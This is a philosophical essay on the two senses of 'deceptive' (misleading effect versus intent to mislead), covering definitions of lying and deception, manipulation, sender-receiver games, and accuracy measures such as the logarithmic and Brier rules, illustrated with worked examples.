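# Deceptive information and deceptive action: the effect sense and the intent sense of deception

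## What two things does the word "deceptive" mean?

The adjective "deceptive" has two uses in philosophy, biology, economics, and consumer protection. A food label is deceptive if it leads shoppers to believe something false about the food. A manufacturer's conduct is deceptive if he worded the label to make shoppers believe something false. The two often occur together, which is probably why one word covers both, but either can occur without the other.

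A comment on *Formalizing Deception*, a LessWrong post that tries to define deception mathematically, distinguishes two uses of "deceptive". The word can describe information that leads someone to believe something false, or an action performed with the intent to present another person with such information. The commenter used the distinction to diagnose a problem with the post, whose test asks whether an all-knowing ally of the receiver would want an observation removed from the receiver's mind. That test ignores what the speaker believed. The comment also sketched a formula for the second use and claimed that no single formalism could cover both. The commenter later withdrew their endorsement of the comment, so the distinction has to be judged on its merits.

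In the *effect sense*, information is deceptive because of its effect on the person who receives it. In the *intent sense*, an act is deceptive because someone does it to mislead.

The commenter's wording of the intent sense needs clarifying, because it could be read to cover honest mistakes. Suppose Carol has picked up a wrong train time and passes it on to a friend in good faith. She intends to present information that is deceptive in the effect sense, but she isn't trying to mislead her friend. The intent sense must therefore depend on what the person is trying to do, as that person understands it. This also means that someone can try to mislead with information that turns out to be correct.

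### The train at five or six

Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that the train leaves at five and a 10% chance that it leaves at six. Carol starts at 50/50 between the two times, and she gives 80% to whichever one Ben names. Ben either says "five", which he believes, or says "six" to mislead her. His belief about the train may be right or wrong.

These percentages are *credences*, or degrees of belief. Someone who is 80% confident of a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it, and a person's credences in a full set of rival possibilities should sum to 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). Credences are useful here because a message can do harm without producing an outright false belief. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), Fallis and Lewis give the example of a big bet in poker, which may not convince the opponent that the bettor has a strong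 hand but may raise enough doubt to make him fold.

Carol's 80% need not be gullibility. Suppose she thinks that Ben names the right time on four occasions out of five, whichever time that is. Before he speaks she has four possibilities in view:

- the train leaves at five and Ben says "five" (0.4);
- the train leaves at five and Ben says "six" (0.1);
- the train leaves at six and Ben says "six" (0.4);
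- the train leaves at six and Ben says "five" (0.1).

Ben says "six". Carol sets the two possibilities in which he says "five" to zero and scales up the remaining 0.1 and 0.4 until they sum to 1, which gives 0.2 for five o'clock and 0.8 for six. This procedure, conditionalization, is the standard Bayesian rule for responding to evidence. Her 0.8 is correct if Ben's 90% is well founded and he speaks honestly on seven occasions out of eight, since 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8.

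Crossing Ben's aim with the actual departure time gives four cases.

| Case | Ben's aim and words | Train leaves at | Carol's credence in the true time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and misleading | Aims to mislead, says "six" | Five | Falls from 0.5 to 0.2 |
| Intended but not misleading | Aims to mislead, says "six" | Six | Rises from 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Misleading but not intended | Says what he believes, "five" | Six | Falls from 0.5 to 0.2 |
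| Neither | Says what he believes, "five" | Five | Rises from 0.5 to 0.8 |

Ben's failed attempt to mislead Carol leaves her as well informed as an honest, correct answer would, and his honest mistake leaves her as badly informed as a successful lie would. A reader therefore can't infer Ben's aim from the last column, or the effect on Carol from his aim alone.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples of both mixed cases. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta wants to mislead his interrogators about where his comrade Ramon Gris is. He believes that Gris is hiding with his cousins, so he tells them that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta intends to deceive his interrogators, but what he tells them is true.

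For the opposite case, the entry describes Steffi telling Paul about a Friday talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has said something true in good faith, and Paul now has a false belief, which shows that a speaker can mislead without being mistaken. In a variant that matches Ben's honest mistake, she wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so.

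The case "intended but not misleading" also has more than one form. Ibbieta's hearers ended up better informed, but other attempts to mislead may have no effect. If a girl says she has no homework and her listener does not believe her, the listener's credences may not change, even though the girl tried to mislead.

Researchers on political communication have separately arrived at a similar grid. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021) distinguish unintentional misinformation from intentional disinformation, a distinction that became important in their field after 2016, and either kind may or may not mislead the people who receive it. Everyday definitions often combine the two senses. LessWrong's tag page *Deception* defines deception as sharing information in a way that intentionally misleads others, which covers only the case in which Ben both tries to mislead and succeeds.

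### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The verbs *lie*, *mislead* and *deceive* also differ in meaning. To *lie*, on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. To *mislead* is to make someone's beliefs or credences less accurate, whatever the cause. To *deceive*, on the traditional definition, is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

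"Lie" describes what the speaker does, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie, and so is Ibbieta's statement about the cemetery. "Deceive", by contrast, is a success verb like "persuade", so a speaker who produces no false belief has only tried to deceive. If Ben says "six" and the train does leave at six, he has lied to Carol without misleading or deceiving her. If he honestly says "five" and the train leaves at six, he has misled her without lying. Philosophers disagree about whether he has also deceived her, because some allow that people can deceive by mistake.

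A statement can also mislead without being false. In an example from the same entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call her answer a *palter*, a truthful statement meant to suggest something false. A speaker can even mislead by telling the truth to a listener who distrusts him. In an old joke, two travellers are on a train from Moscow, and one says that he is going to Pinsk. The other calls him a liar, reasoning that he really is going to Pinsk but wants people to think he is going to Minsk.

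Conversely, a false statement can correct an error. Another commenter under *Formalizing Deception* imagined Alice, who believes that there is an invisible dragon in her garage. Bob tells her, falsely, that dragons cannot stand the smell of motor oil. Alice remembers the puddle of oil on the garage floor and stops believing in the dragon. So whether a statement is true, whether it misleads, and what the speaker intended are separate questions.

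The economist Joel Sobel distinguishes lying from deception slightly differently. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), he makes lying depend only on the accepted meaning of a message, not on any intention to mislead. If everyone understands the message as "the state of the world is one of these", and the actual state is not among them, the message is a lie. Deception, for Sobel, involves the listener's beliefs, and he uses a third term, *damage*, for messages that lead the listener to worse decisions. His definition of lying departs from the traditional one, but it has some support in ordinary usage. He cites an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie.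 The speaker's belief mattered most, since the four stories people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

### Senders, receivers and equilibrium

Much of the formal work on deception uses the *sender-receiver game*, a model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. The world is in one of several states. The sender sees which one and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. The state and the act determine what each of them gains. Lewis was interested in games where both want the same outcome. Later work added conflicts of interest, which give the sender a motive to mislead.

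In such a game, the sender's *strategy* is a rule that assigns a signal to each state (or a probability to each signal in each state), and the receiver's is a rule that assigns an act to each signal. A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose, in the train story, that Ben gains only if Carol misses the train, Carol gains only if she catches it, and she can be on the platform at only one of the two times. Ben always names the time he thinks less likely, and Carol always goes at the time he names. If his 90% is well founded, she catches one train in ten. This is not an equilibrium, because she would catch nine in ten by going at the other time. Once she switches, Ben does better by naming the time he thinks more likely, and then she does better by trusting him again. It is an equilibrium, however, if Ben picks a time by tossing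 a coin and Carol ignores him. Economists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and Sobel notes that every game in which talk is free has one.

Fallis and Lewis do not limit their use of the model to equilibria, because they think deception may be one of the forces that push senders and receivers towards equilibrium. They do assume that the receiver responds as well as possible to the sender's strategy, so that their examples of deception do not depend on the victim being ignorant or irrational.

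The standard game also leaves out the sender's uncertainty. Its sender sees the true state, whereas Ben is only 90% sure of it. A sender who always knows the truth cannot make an honest mistake about it or tell a lie that turns out to be true. Both mixed cases in the train story depend on Ben's uncertainty, so a formal treatment of them has to include it.

### What can be deceptive

The adjective attaches to at least four different things: messages, acts, strategies and people.

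Whether a message misleads depends on the state of the world and on the receiver. The words "the train leaves at six" make Carol's beliefs less accurate on a day when it leaves at five and more accurate on a day when it leaves at six. They don't change the beliefs of someone who has just read the timetable. Fallis and Lewis therefore ask whether sending a particular signal in a particular state is deceptive, rather than whether the signal itself is.

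An *act* is something someone does, so it can have an aim as well as an effect. It need not involve words. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though he were leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief.

A deceptive *strategy* can produce some harmless messages, and a strategy that isn't deceptive can produce some misleading ones. If Ben's 90% confidence is well founded, his rule of naming the time he believes in misleads Carol about one day in ten and informs her on the other nine. If he names the opposite time instead, he misleads her about nine days in ten, as long as she goes on trusting him. *Algorithms of Deception* applies the effect sense to strategies, treating deception as communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions less accurate. By that standard, Ben's honest rule is not deceptive, because it leaves Carol better informed on the whole. Sobel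 uses a stricter standard based on truth instead of effect, under which a strategy is dishonest if it produces a lie in even one state.

A *person* is presumably deceptive if they are disposed to act in order to mislead. One lie would hardly be enough to make Ben deceptive, and many honest errors would make him unreliable, not deceptive.

It is not obvious whether a theory of deception should define deceptive messages or deceptive strategies first. *Deception as Mimicry* argues that relying on signalling games, which emphasize the deceptive signal, has tended to suggest the wrong kind of definition. Some disagreements about deception may well arise because one person is judging a single message and another is judging the strategy behind it.

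### Intended and merely foreseen effects

The intent sense also depends on the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects. An *intended* effect is one that the agent acts to bring about, either as the goal or as a means to it. A merely *foreseen* effect is one that the agent expects but does not aim at. The usual example comes from the ethics of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and expects the bombs to kill civilians nearby. Both may be equally certain of the same number of deaths, but only the terror bomber needs those deaths for the plan to work.

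Misleading someone can have the same structure. Suppose Ben calls "six!" across the station hall to his sister, whose train leaves at six. He can see that Carol, who is catching a different train, is within earshot and will think he means hers. In one version, he calls out so that his sister will know when to go, and he expects Carol's error without wanting it. In another, his sister already knows the time, and he calls out so that Carol will overhear and be misled. His words, their effect on Carol and his expectation of that effect are the same in both versions, but only the second is deceptive in the intent sense. A definition based solely on what the sender expects would not distinguish them.

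### Who needs which sense

The effect sense is most useful to a receiver who wants protection from error. If Carol arrives at six to find that the train left at five, she has missed it whether Ben lied to her, made a mistake or was talking to his sister. To catch her trains, she should want to screen out every message that would send her to the platform at the wrong time, including the honest errors that a screen for malicious messages would miss. *Formalizing Deception* defends its choice on similar grounds, since the receiver in its main example cares more about avoiding a wrong decision than about having an accurate picture of the world.

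Someone judging the sender needs the intent sense. A friend deciding whether to blame Ben wants to know what he was trying to do, and the actual departure time is poor evidence of that. Ben said "six" to mislead Carol both on the day the train left at five and on the day it left at six. Judging him by results would excuse him on the second day only because he was wrong about when the train left.

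The two interests overlap when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Carol may care about Ben's aims only because they help her predict his next message. She might discover that he said "six" to mislead her, and that she reached the platform on time only by luck. She has lost nothing so far, but if he keeps trying to mislead her and she keeps trusting him, she can expect to miss nine of the next ten trains.

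## Does deceiving someone require the intention to deceive?

Most philosophers who have addressed this question think that deceiving someone requires the intention to deceive. They would say that if Ben tells Carol the wrong time in good faith, he misleads her but does not deceive her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and Paul Faulkner among those who hold this view. It also lists Roderick Chisholm, Thomas Feehan and Bernard Gert, who disagree and think that people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake.

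### The traditional analysis

Deceiving someone is traditionally defined as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This definition combines the two senses of "deceptive", since the deceiver must intend the false belief and the victim must end up with it. Only one of the four cases in the train story meets the definition, the one in which Ben says "six" to mislead Carol and the train leaves at five.

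The definition needs its clause about what the deceiver knows or believes, because the word "intentionally" doesn't exclude honest mistakes by itself. In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, James Edwin Mahon considered a shorter definition, on which deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. That definition would count Ben's honest mistake as deception if Carol believed him, since he intends her to believe what he says and it is false. The longer definition excludes his mistake because he believes what he says.

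Carson would relax this clause slightly, so that a deceiver need not believe that the victim's new belief is false, as long as he doesn't believe it is true. A case from Bas van Fraassen supports him. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Mahon replies that Michael may only have misled Gertrude about the bridge, while deceiving her about his own beliefs. That is fair if Michael spoke as though he knew. But Gertrude seems to have a complaint about the bridge as well as about Michael's candour, and Carson's version explains both without counting honest mistakes as deception. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, similarly requires that the deceiver, at the time, think the claim false or be unconvinced of it, and that she offer evidence she believes to be fake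 or insufficient.

The false belief also has to come about in the right way. If Andrew operates on a friend's brain to make him believe that there are vampires in England, Andrew has not deceived him. Mahon therefore requires the deceiver to bring about evidence on which the victim bases the belief. Andrew meets this requirement if he writes a book that purports to prove that there are vampires in England and his friend believes it. According to Mahon, he doesn't meet it if he merely gets his friend to read someone else's book. This is hard to accept, because someone who gives a friend a book he knows to be wrong, so that the friend will believe it, seems to have supplied the evidence even though he didn't write it.

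Another difficulty is that the traditional analysis defines deception in terms of belief, so whether a deceiver succeeds depends on how high a credence must be to count as belief. When Ben says "six" on a day when the train leaves at five, Carol's credence in six rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If belief requires a credence of 0.9, she has no false belief and Ben has failed to deceive her, even though she will now go to the platform at the wrong time. The simplest fix is to count making someone's credence less accurate as success too.

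### Chisholm and Feehan's eight ways to deceive

Chisholm and Feehan (1977) had a much broader conception of deceiving. They distinguished four effects a deceiver can have on a victim's beliefs, and held that he can produce each by *commission* (contributing to it causally) or by *omission* (allowing it to happen). This gives eight kinds of deception.

| What happens to the victim | By commission | By omission |
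|---|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief | Telling Carol the wrong time | Letting someone believe a news story that a chief executive resigned over his health, when one knows that the company forced him out |
| Keeps a false belief | Leaving half-eaten biscuits for a child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus | Not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Distracting a forgetful person so that he forgets something for good | Not stopping the distraction |
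| Fails to gain a true belief | Hiding the part of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Chisholm and Feehan called the effects in the top two rows *positive* deception and those in the bottom two *negative* deception. Few people would object to counting the second row as deception. The child who finds the biscuits already believed in Santa Claus, but would have stopped believing, or been more likely to stop, if her parents had not put them there.

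Negative deception is more controversial. Mahon argues that it isn't deception, because its victim ends up ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships, and Mahon thinks this makes them ignorant without deceiving them. Chisholm and Feehan themselves conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

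Credences complicate Mahon's reply. Suppose that Carol is 80% confident in five o'clock, the correct time, and Ben confuses her until she is at 50/50. She has no false belief, but he has misled her because her credences have become less accurate. Now suppose that she starts at 50/50 and Ben hides the timetable. Her credences don't change, though they would have become more accurate if she had read it. Mahon's distinction between ignorance and error fits the second case better than the first, although he would classify both as causing ignorance.

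Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, holds that half-truths and lies of omission can be as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies, and that keeping silent can even be lying where people would take the silence as a communication. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Luis Meza did not speak or raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Most silences convey nothing so definite, but if deceiving by omission also requires no intention, as Chisholm and Feehan thought, a great many of them would count as deception. A passenger who knows the right time and doesn't mention it to Carol would deceive her, because he allows her to go on without a true belief. This is a good reason to require an intention, at least for omissions.

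*The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) translates Chisholm and Feehan's categories into a formal logic of action and belief. It defines deception by commission and by omission, and also studies intended deception. It describes the reasoning as *nonmonotonic*, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion without contradicting any of the facts that supported it. For example, someone might conclude that Ben's words caused Carol's error, then have to withdraw that conclusion after learning that she had already read an out-of-date timetable.

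### Mele's keys

Alfred Mele argued in 1997 that people can deceive without intending to. In a sentence like "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", "deceived" means "mistaken". Mele cites the *Oxford English Dictionary* for a corresponding active sense, in which to deceive is "to cause to believe what is false". He recalls telling his son, wrongly but in good faith, that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. His son believed him. Mele concludes that he deceived his son in this sense, though he did not do so intentionally and did not cause him to believe anything that Mele himself disbelieved.

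The philosopher Vladimir Krstić grants that "deceived" can mean "mistaken" and that people can cause false beliefs without meaning to, but he denies that Mele's conclusion follows. It would follow only if deceiving were the same as causing a false belief, and Krstić thinks it isn't, because misperceiving and miscalculating also cause false beliefs.

Krstić is right that we can't infer anything about the verb from the adjective, since a traveller can be lost without anyone having lost him. But Mele also cites the dictionary for the active use. Misperception is a weak counterexample to the dictionary's definition, because someone who misperceives a thing gives himself a false belief, and Mele could read the definition as covering only false beliefs caused in somebody else. The brain operation is a better counterexample, because Andrew causes a false belief in another person without deceiving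 him. It shows that the dictionary's definition is incomplete, but not that Mele's case falls outside the correct one.

People say "The light deceived me" without attributing any aim to the light. But when the subject is a person, a lack of intent seems to rebut the charge of deception. A father whose son says "You deceived me" can answer, "No, I was mistaken." That answer wouldn't make sense if the son had said "You gave me the wrong information." This suggests that the use Mele found is real, but that people usually mean something narrower when they say that one person deceived another. Mele could probably accept this, since he claimed only to have deceived his son in the sense he had identified.

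He also wanted the broader use because he was trying to explain self-deception. If deceiving requires intention, a self-deceiver must set out to make himself believe something he already thinks is false, while somehow hiding the plan from himself. Allowing people to deceive unintentionally removes the paradox. Krstić objects that this move also turns self-deception into a mere error. Krstić agrees that people can deceive without intending to, but only when their behaviour has the function of misleading, which a sincere report about some keys does not.

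Even if Mele did not deceive his son, the example can't show that deception requires intention. Mele did not intend to mislead, but he also believed what he said, and Wehofsits's condition would exclude him for that reason alone. A better test would be someone who knows that his words will mislead but does not intend them to, such as Ben calling out the time to his sister while Carol is within earshot.

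### Causing false beliefs by manipulation

Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, accepts that deceiving requires intention. He thinks the traditional analysis is still too broad, because someone who intentionally causes a false belief may have manipulated the victim without deceiving her.

A drug company that knows people associate blue with tranquillity might make its tranquillizers blue, leading buyers to believe, falsely, that they are more potent than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. Someone selling a house might make it smell of fresh pine, leading potential buyers to overestimate its value. Cohen argues that neither has communicated a falsehood, since pills have to be some colour and the buyers saw the house as it was. He also describes two neighbouring shops with the same prices. One puts up a sign about a 3% surcharge for credit cards. The other advertises the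 same difference as a discount for cash, expecting most customers to conclude that its prices are lower.

Cohen explains these cases by distinguishing the "form" of judgment from its "content". A deceiver lets the victim's judgment work normally but gives it false data. A manipulator interferes with how the judgment works, for example by drawing attention away from something relevant. Deception therefore requires communicating a falsehood that the victim takes to justify her belief. Cohen includes falsehoods that a speaker only implies, so Mary's true but evasive answer about Valentino would qualify. He also includes gestures with a conventional meaning, such as packing a bag in Kant's example.

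The distinction matters to him for moral reasons. He regards the duty not to communicate falsehoods as a negative duty, which is normally stricter than any positive duty to make sure other people reason well. He adds that ordinary social life would be impossible without some manipulation, such as smiling to put people at ease.

The pills and the pine scent are plausible examples of manipulation without deception. Mahon's requirement of evidence may already exclude them from deception, since a pleasant smell isn't evidence of what a house is worth and buyers would be unlikely to cite it as their reason. One can therefore accept Cohen's verdict on these cases without agreeing that deception requires a falsehood. The cash discount is harder, because the customers do base their belief on the sign. Under Mahon's definition, the shopkeeper deceives them if he chose the wording to produce a belief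 he knew to be false, whereas Cohen insists that accurate information in a perfectly natural form can't be deception.

Another of Cohen's cases is harder to reconcile with his own account. A tells B something false that B finds too implausible to accept on A's word. B then reflects that saying it would be an unreasonable risk if it weren't true, and that A doesn't take such risks. B therefore believes it, as A planned. Cohen says that A has manipulated B but not deceived him, because the belief rests on B's misjudgment of A and not on the falsehood.

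A numerical example makes this doubtful. Suppose B starts with a credence of 0.1 in the claim, and thinks A would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false. After hearing it, his credence should be 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 0.83. B may be wrong about A's character, but his reasoning is sound. He treats A's words as evidence, just as Carol treats Ben's when her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If Ben deceives Carol, it is hard to see why A doesn't deceive B. Cohen could reply that Carol takes Ben's word and B doesn't take A's, but in terms of probabilities this is only a difference of degree.

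Krstić has replied to this line of argument twice (the abstracts are on PhilPeople). In 2019 he and Saville argued that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it, and that deception under uncertainty need not add a false premise to that reasoning. B's case seems to illustrate the first claim. In 2024 Krstić rejected what he considers the strongest argument for non-deceptive manipulation of this kind. According to that argument, compromising a victim's reasoning is manipulation and not deception, while exposing her to misleading evidence that justifies her false belief is the reverse. Krstić seems right to resist so sharp a division, because one act can do both. A salesman who misstates a contract to a tired customer, while hurrying him so that he won't think it over, both interferes with the customer's reasoning and gives him false evidence.

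Cohen also exempts some speakers who do convince people of falsehoods. He imagines someone who has survived such an improbable series of events that nobody would believe an exact account. She changes some details so that her listeners will accept the true story as a whole. Cohen says this isn't deception if the exact truth would have left them with a false picture of what happened and they care about the overall story, not the details. The same reasoning might excuse Bob, whose falsehood about motor oil led Alice to stop believing in the dragon. But Bob intended her to believe the falsehood, and on the traditional analysis he deceived her about the oil, even though she ended up with a more accurate view of what was in her garage.

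### How people use the words

Evidence about ordinary usage might help with Mele's case, but most of the experiments have been about lying. Researchers do not appear to have published a study of whether people would say that an honestly mistaken speaker "deceived" his hearer, or that a speaker "deceived" someone who did not believe him.

Turri and Turri ran four experiments in which participants read short scenarios and judged whether someone had lied. The audience's uptake of a statement could influence this judgment. In at least some contexts, the judgment that someone had lied did not depend on participants thinking that he meant to deceive. In an earlier experiment, from 2015, the same researchers described speakers who made statements in order to deceive. When the statement was false, 90% of participants called it a lie, but only 10% did so when it was true. This suggests that most people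 would deny that Sartre's prisoner lied about the cemetery, contrary to the traditional definition of lying.

These results don't automatically apply to "deceive". Unlike lying, deceiving requires success but no statement, so an experiment on whether success or intent matters could easily come out differently for deceiving than for lying.

The closest work is about self-deception. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2025), in *Self-Deception*, tested several features that philosophers have proposed as conditions for it, including intent, a change of belief and a motive. In two experiments, participants treated such features as sufficient for self-deception but not necessary. In a third, most participants added up several features, and only a minority treated any feature or combination of features as both necessary and sufficient. In one of the paper's examples, Rebecca has moved to California for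 a man named Josh but does not believe that this was her reason. Some philosophers say that she is deceiving herself only if she is trying to, while others say that it is enough if she is motivated to believe something false about the move. The experiments suggest that ordinary speakers don't consistently follow either rule. They may be equally flexible about deceiving other people, in which case "Mele deceived his son" could seem acceptable to some of them and wrong to others. But people may apply different standards to self-deception, because the deceiver and the victim are the same person.

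## How can the misleading effect of a message be measured?

To find out whether Ben has misled Carol, we compare how accurate her credences about the train's departure time were before and after he spoke. When there are only two possible times, any fall in her credence in the true one raises her credence in the false one by the same amount, so her beliefs have clearly become less accurate. With three or more possibilities, one message can make her more confident of both the truth and a particular falsehood, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh these effects against each other.

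### Skyrms's test

In his book *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. This test depends only on probabilities. For a signal to count as deceptive, Skyrms also requires that the misinformation benefit the sender, among other conditions.

These probabilities don't have to be anyone's credences, because Skyrms wanted a theory that would also apply to bacteria. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) explains that a signal "changes" the probability of a state only in the sense that the state is more or less probable given the signal than it is otherwise. If Ben is usually right, the train is more likely to leave at six on the days when he says "six", and this would be true even if Carol had never thought about probabilities.

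Godfrey-Smith also notes that many signals carry accurate information and misinformation at once. Suppose the train might leave at five, six or seven, each with probability 1/3, and it actually leaves at five. A message that changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 correctly raises the probability of five and lowers that of seven, but wrongly raises that of six. By Skyrms's test the message misinforms Carol, although most people would say it helped her.

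### The three cups

Fallis and Lewis argue that the test is too broad. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You choose the third cup, and it is empty. Your credences about where the ball is move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

If the ball is under the first cup, your credence in the falsehood that it is under the second has gone up, so by Skyrms's test you have received misinformation. But you have also learned one place where the ball isn't, which is progress wherever the ball is. Your credences in the first and second cups rose in the same proportion, so seeing the empty cup gave you no reason to prefer either.

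The same thing happens whenever someone rules out one false possibility among three or more without favouring any of the others. The remaining false possibilities become more probable because the probabilities must sum to 1. A detective who cleared one of three suspects would therefore misinform everyone who had suspected all three, unless she also cleared the other innocent suspect.

Skyrms calls a signal of this kind a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith replies that its sender only declines to tell the whole truth. Put into words, the signal means "the first or the second", which is true but less than the sender knows.

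Fallis and Lewis also show that the test gives strange results when one piece of evidence follows another. Suppose the first of three possibilities is true. By this test, evidence that moves your credences from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) misinforms you, because your credence in the second possibility rises. Evidence that moves them back also misinforms you, because your credence in the third rises. If further evidence instead moves them from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), it too misinforms you about the third possibility. Yet the two steps together raise your credence in the truth and lower it in both falsehoods.

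### Scoring a whole set of credences

Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities, taken together, less accurate. This requires an accuracy measure, a rule for scoring how close a set of probabilities is to the truth. Two of the best-known rules give penalties, so a lower score is better.

- **The logarithmic rule.** The penalty is −ln(*t*), where *t* is the credence in the true possibility. It is 0 when *t* is 1, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches 0.
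- **The Brier rule.** The penalty is (1 − *t*)² plus the square of the credence in each false possibility. It runs from 0, for certainty in the truth, to 2, for certainty in a single falsehood.

The logarithmic penalty depends only on the credence in the truth. The Brier penalty also depends on how the remaining credence is divided among the falsehoods, and is higher when more of it is concentrated on one of them.

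On the changes described so far, the two rules agree.

| Change in credences (true possibility first) | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ben names the wrong time: (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8) | 0.69 to 1.61 | 0.50 to 1.28 |
| Ben names the right time: (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) | 0.69 to 0.22 | 0.50 to 0.08 |
| The third cup is empty: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.10 to 0.69 | 0.67 to 0.50 |
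| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.10 to 0.92 | 0.67 to 0.56 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.92 to 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.38 |

Lewis and Fallis note in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that an accuracy measure is usually required to be *strictly proper*. This means that anyone with coherent credences should expect a lower penalty from keeping them than from switching to others without new evidence. The logarithmic and squared measures meet this requirement, but simply subtracting the credence in the truth from 1 does not.

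Simple subtraction fails this requirement. Suppose Carol is 80% confident in six. If she keeps that credence, she expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If she becomes certain of six, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so becoming dogmatic would apparently improve her accuracy. Under the Brier rule, by contrast, she expects 0.32 if she stays at 80% and 0.4 if she becomes certain. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects 0.5 if she stays at 80%, and the penalty is infinite if she is certain and wrong.

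Sometimes we can tell that a signal misleads without choosing a particular measure of accuracy. Fallis and Lewis consider a signal that shifts a receiver's credences from 1/3 for each possibility to 2/9 for the truth, 7/9 for one falsehood and 0 for the other. The effect is hard to judge directly, because the receiver has lost some confidence in the truth but has also ruled out a falsehood. Fallis and Lewis therefore compare both sets of credences with an intermediate set of 1/3 for the truth, 2/3 for the first falsehood and 0 for the other. The intermediate set is no more accurate than the original, because the credence in the truth is the same and the rest is now all on one falsehood. The final set is less accurate than the intermediate one, because it shifts credence from the truth to that falsehood. So the signal misleads on every measure that formal epistemologists have proposed.

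Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of accuracy, and say that nothing in their paper depends on which measure is used. That may be true of their examples, but in others the choice matters a great deal.

### The seeker and the hostile witness

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a post about deceptive signalling, measures how badly a signal misleads by the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gives to the true state. A commenter objected that people act on all their probabilities, not just the one for the true state.

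A seeker is looking for an object that lies to his north, east, south or west, and he has no idea which. He meets a witness who knows. Two thirds of witnesses want to help him and name the right direction, while the rest want to hinder him and name the opposite one. The seeker knows these proportions. The object is to his north, and the witness, who is hostile, says "south".

The seeker can now rule out east and west. Before the witness spoke, the probability that the object was in the south and the witness was helpful was 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The probability that it was in the north and the witness was hostile was 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Scaling these up so that they sum to 1 gives 2/3 for south and 1/3 for north.

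His credence in the truth has therefore risen from 1/4 to 1/3. The logarithmic penalty falls from 1.39 to 1.10, so by that rule the hostile witness has informed him. But the Brier penalty rises from (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75 to (2/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.89, so by the Brier rule she has misled him.

Suppose that walking towards the object is worth 2 to the seeker, walking at right angles to it is worth 1, and walking away from it is worth nothing. Before he met the witness, every direction had an expected value of 1. Now south has an expected value of 1.33 and north 0.67, so he walks south, directly away from the object. The commenter concludes that the witness has deceived him, even though the seeker's credence in the truth went up.

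This case differs from the three cups because the witness's answer rules out two directions and also makes south twice as probable as north, when the two had been equally probable. The logarithmic penalty doesn't reflect the shift from north to south, since it would be the same if the remaining 2/3 of the probability were spread evenly over the three false directions.

### Is the Brier rule better?

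The seeker's case favours the Brier rule, but the rule has the awkward result that someone can become less accurate by correctly ruling out a false possibility. Lewis and Fallis imagine a detective who gives credences of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 to Tom, Dick and Harry being the murderer. Tom did it. The detective finds evidence that rules out Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so her credences become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The logarithmic penalty falls from 1.95 to 1.39, but the Brier penalty rises slightly, from 1.10 to 1.13.

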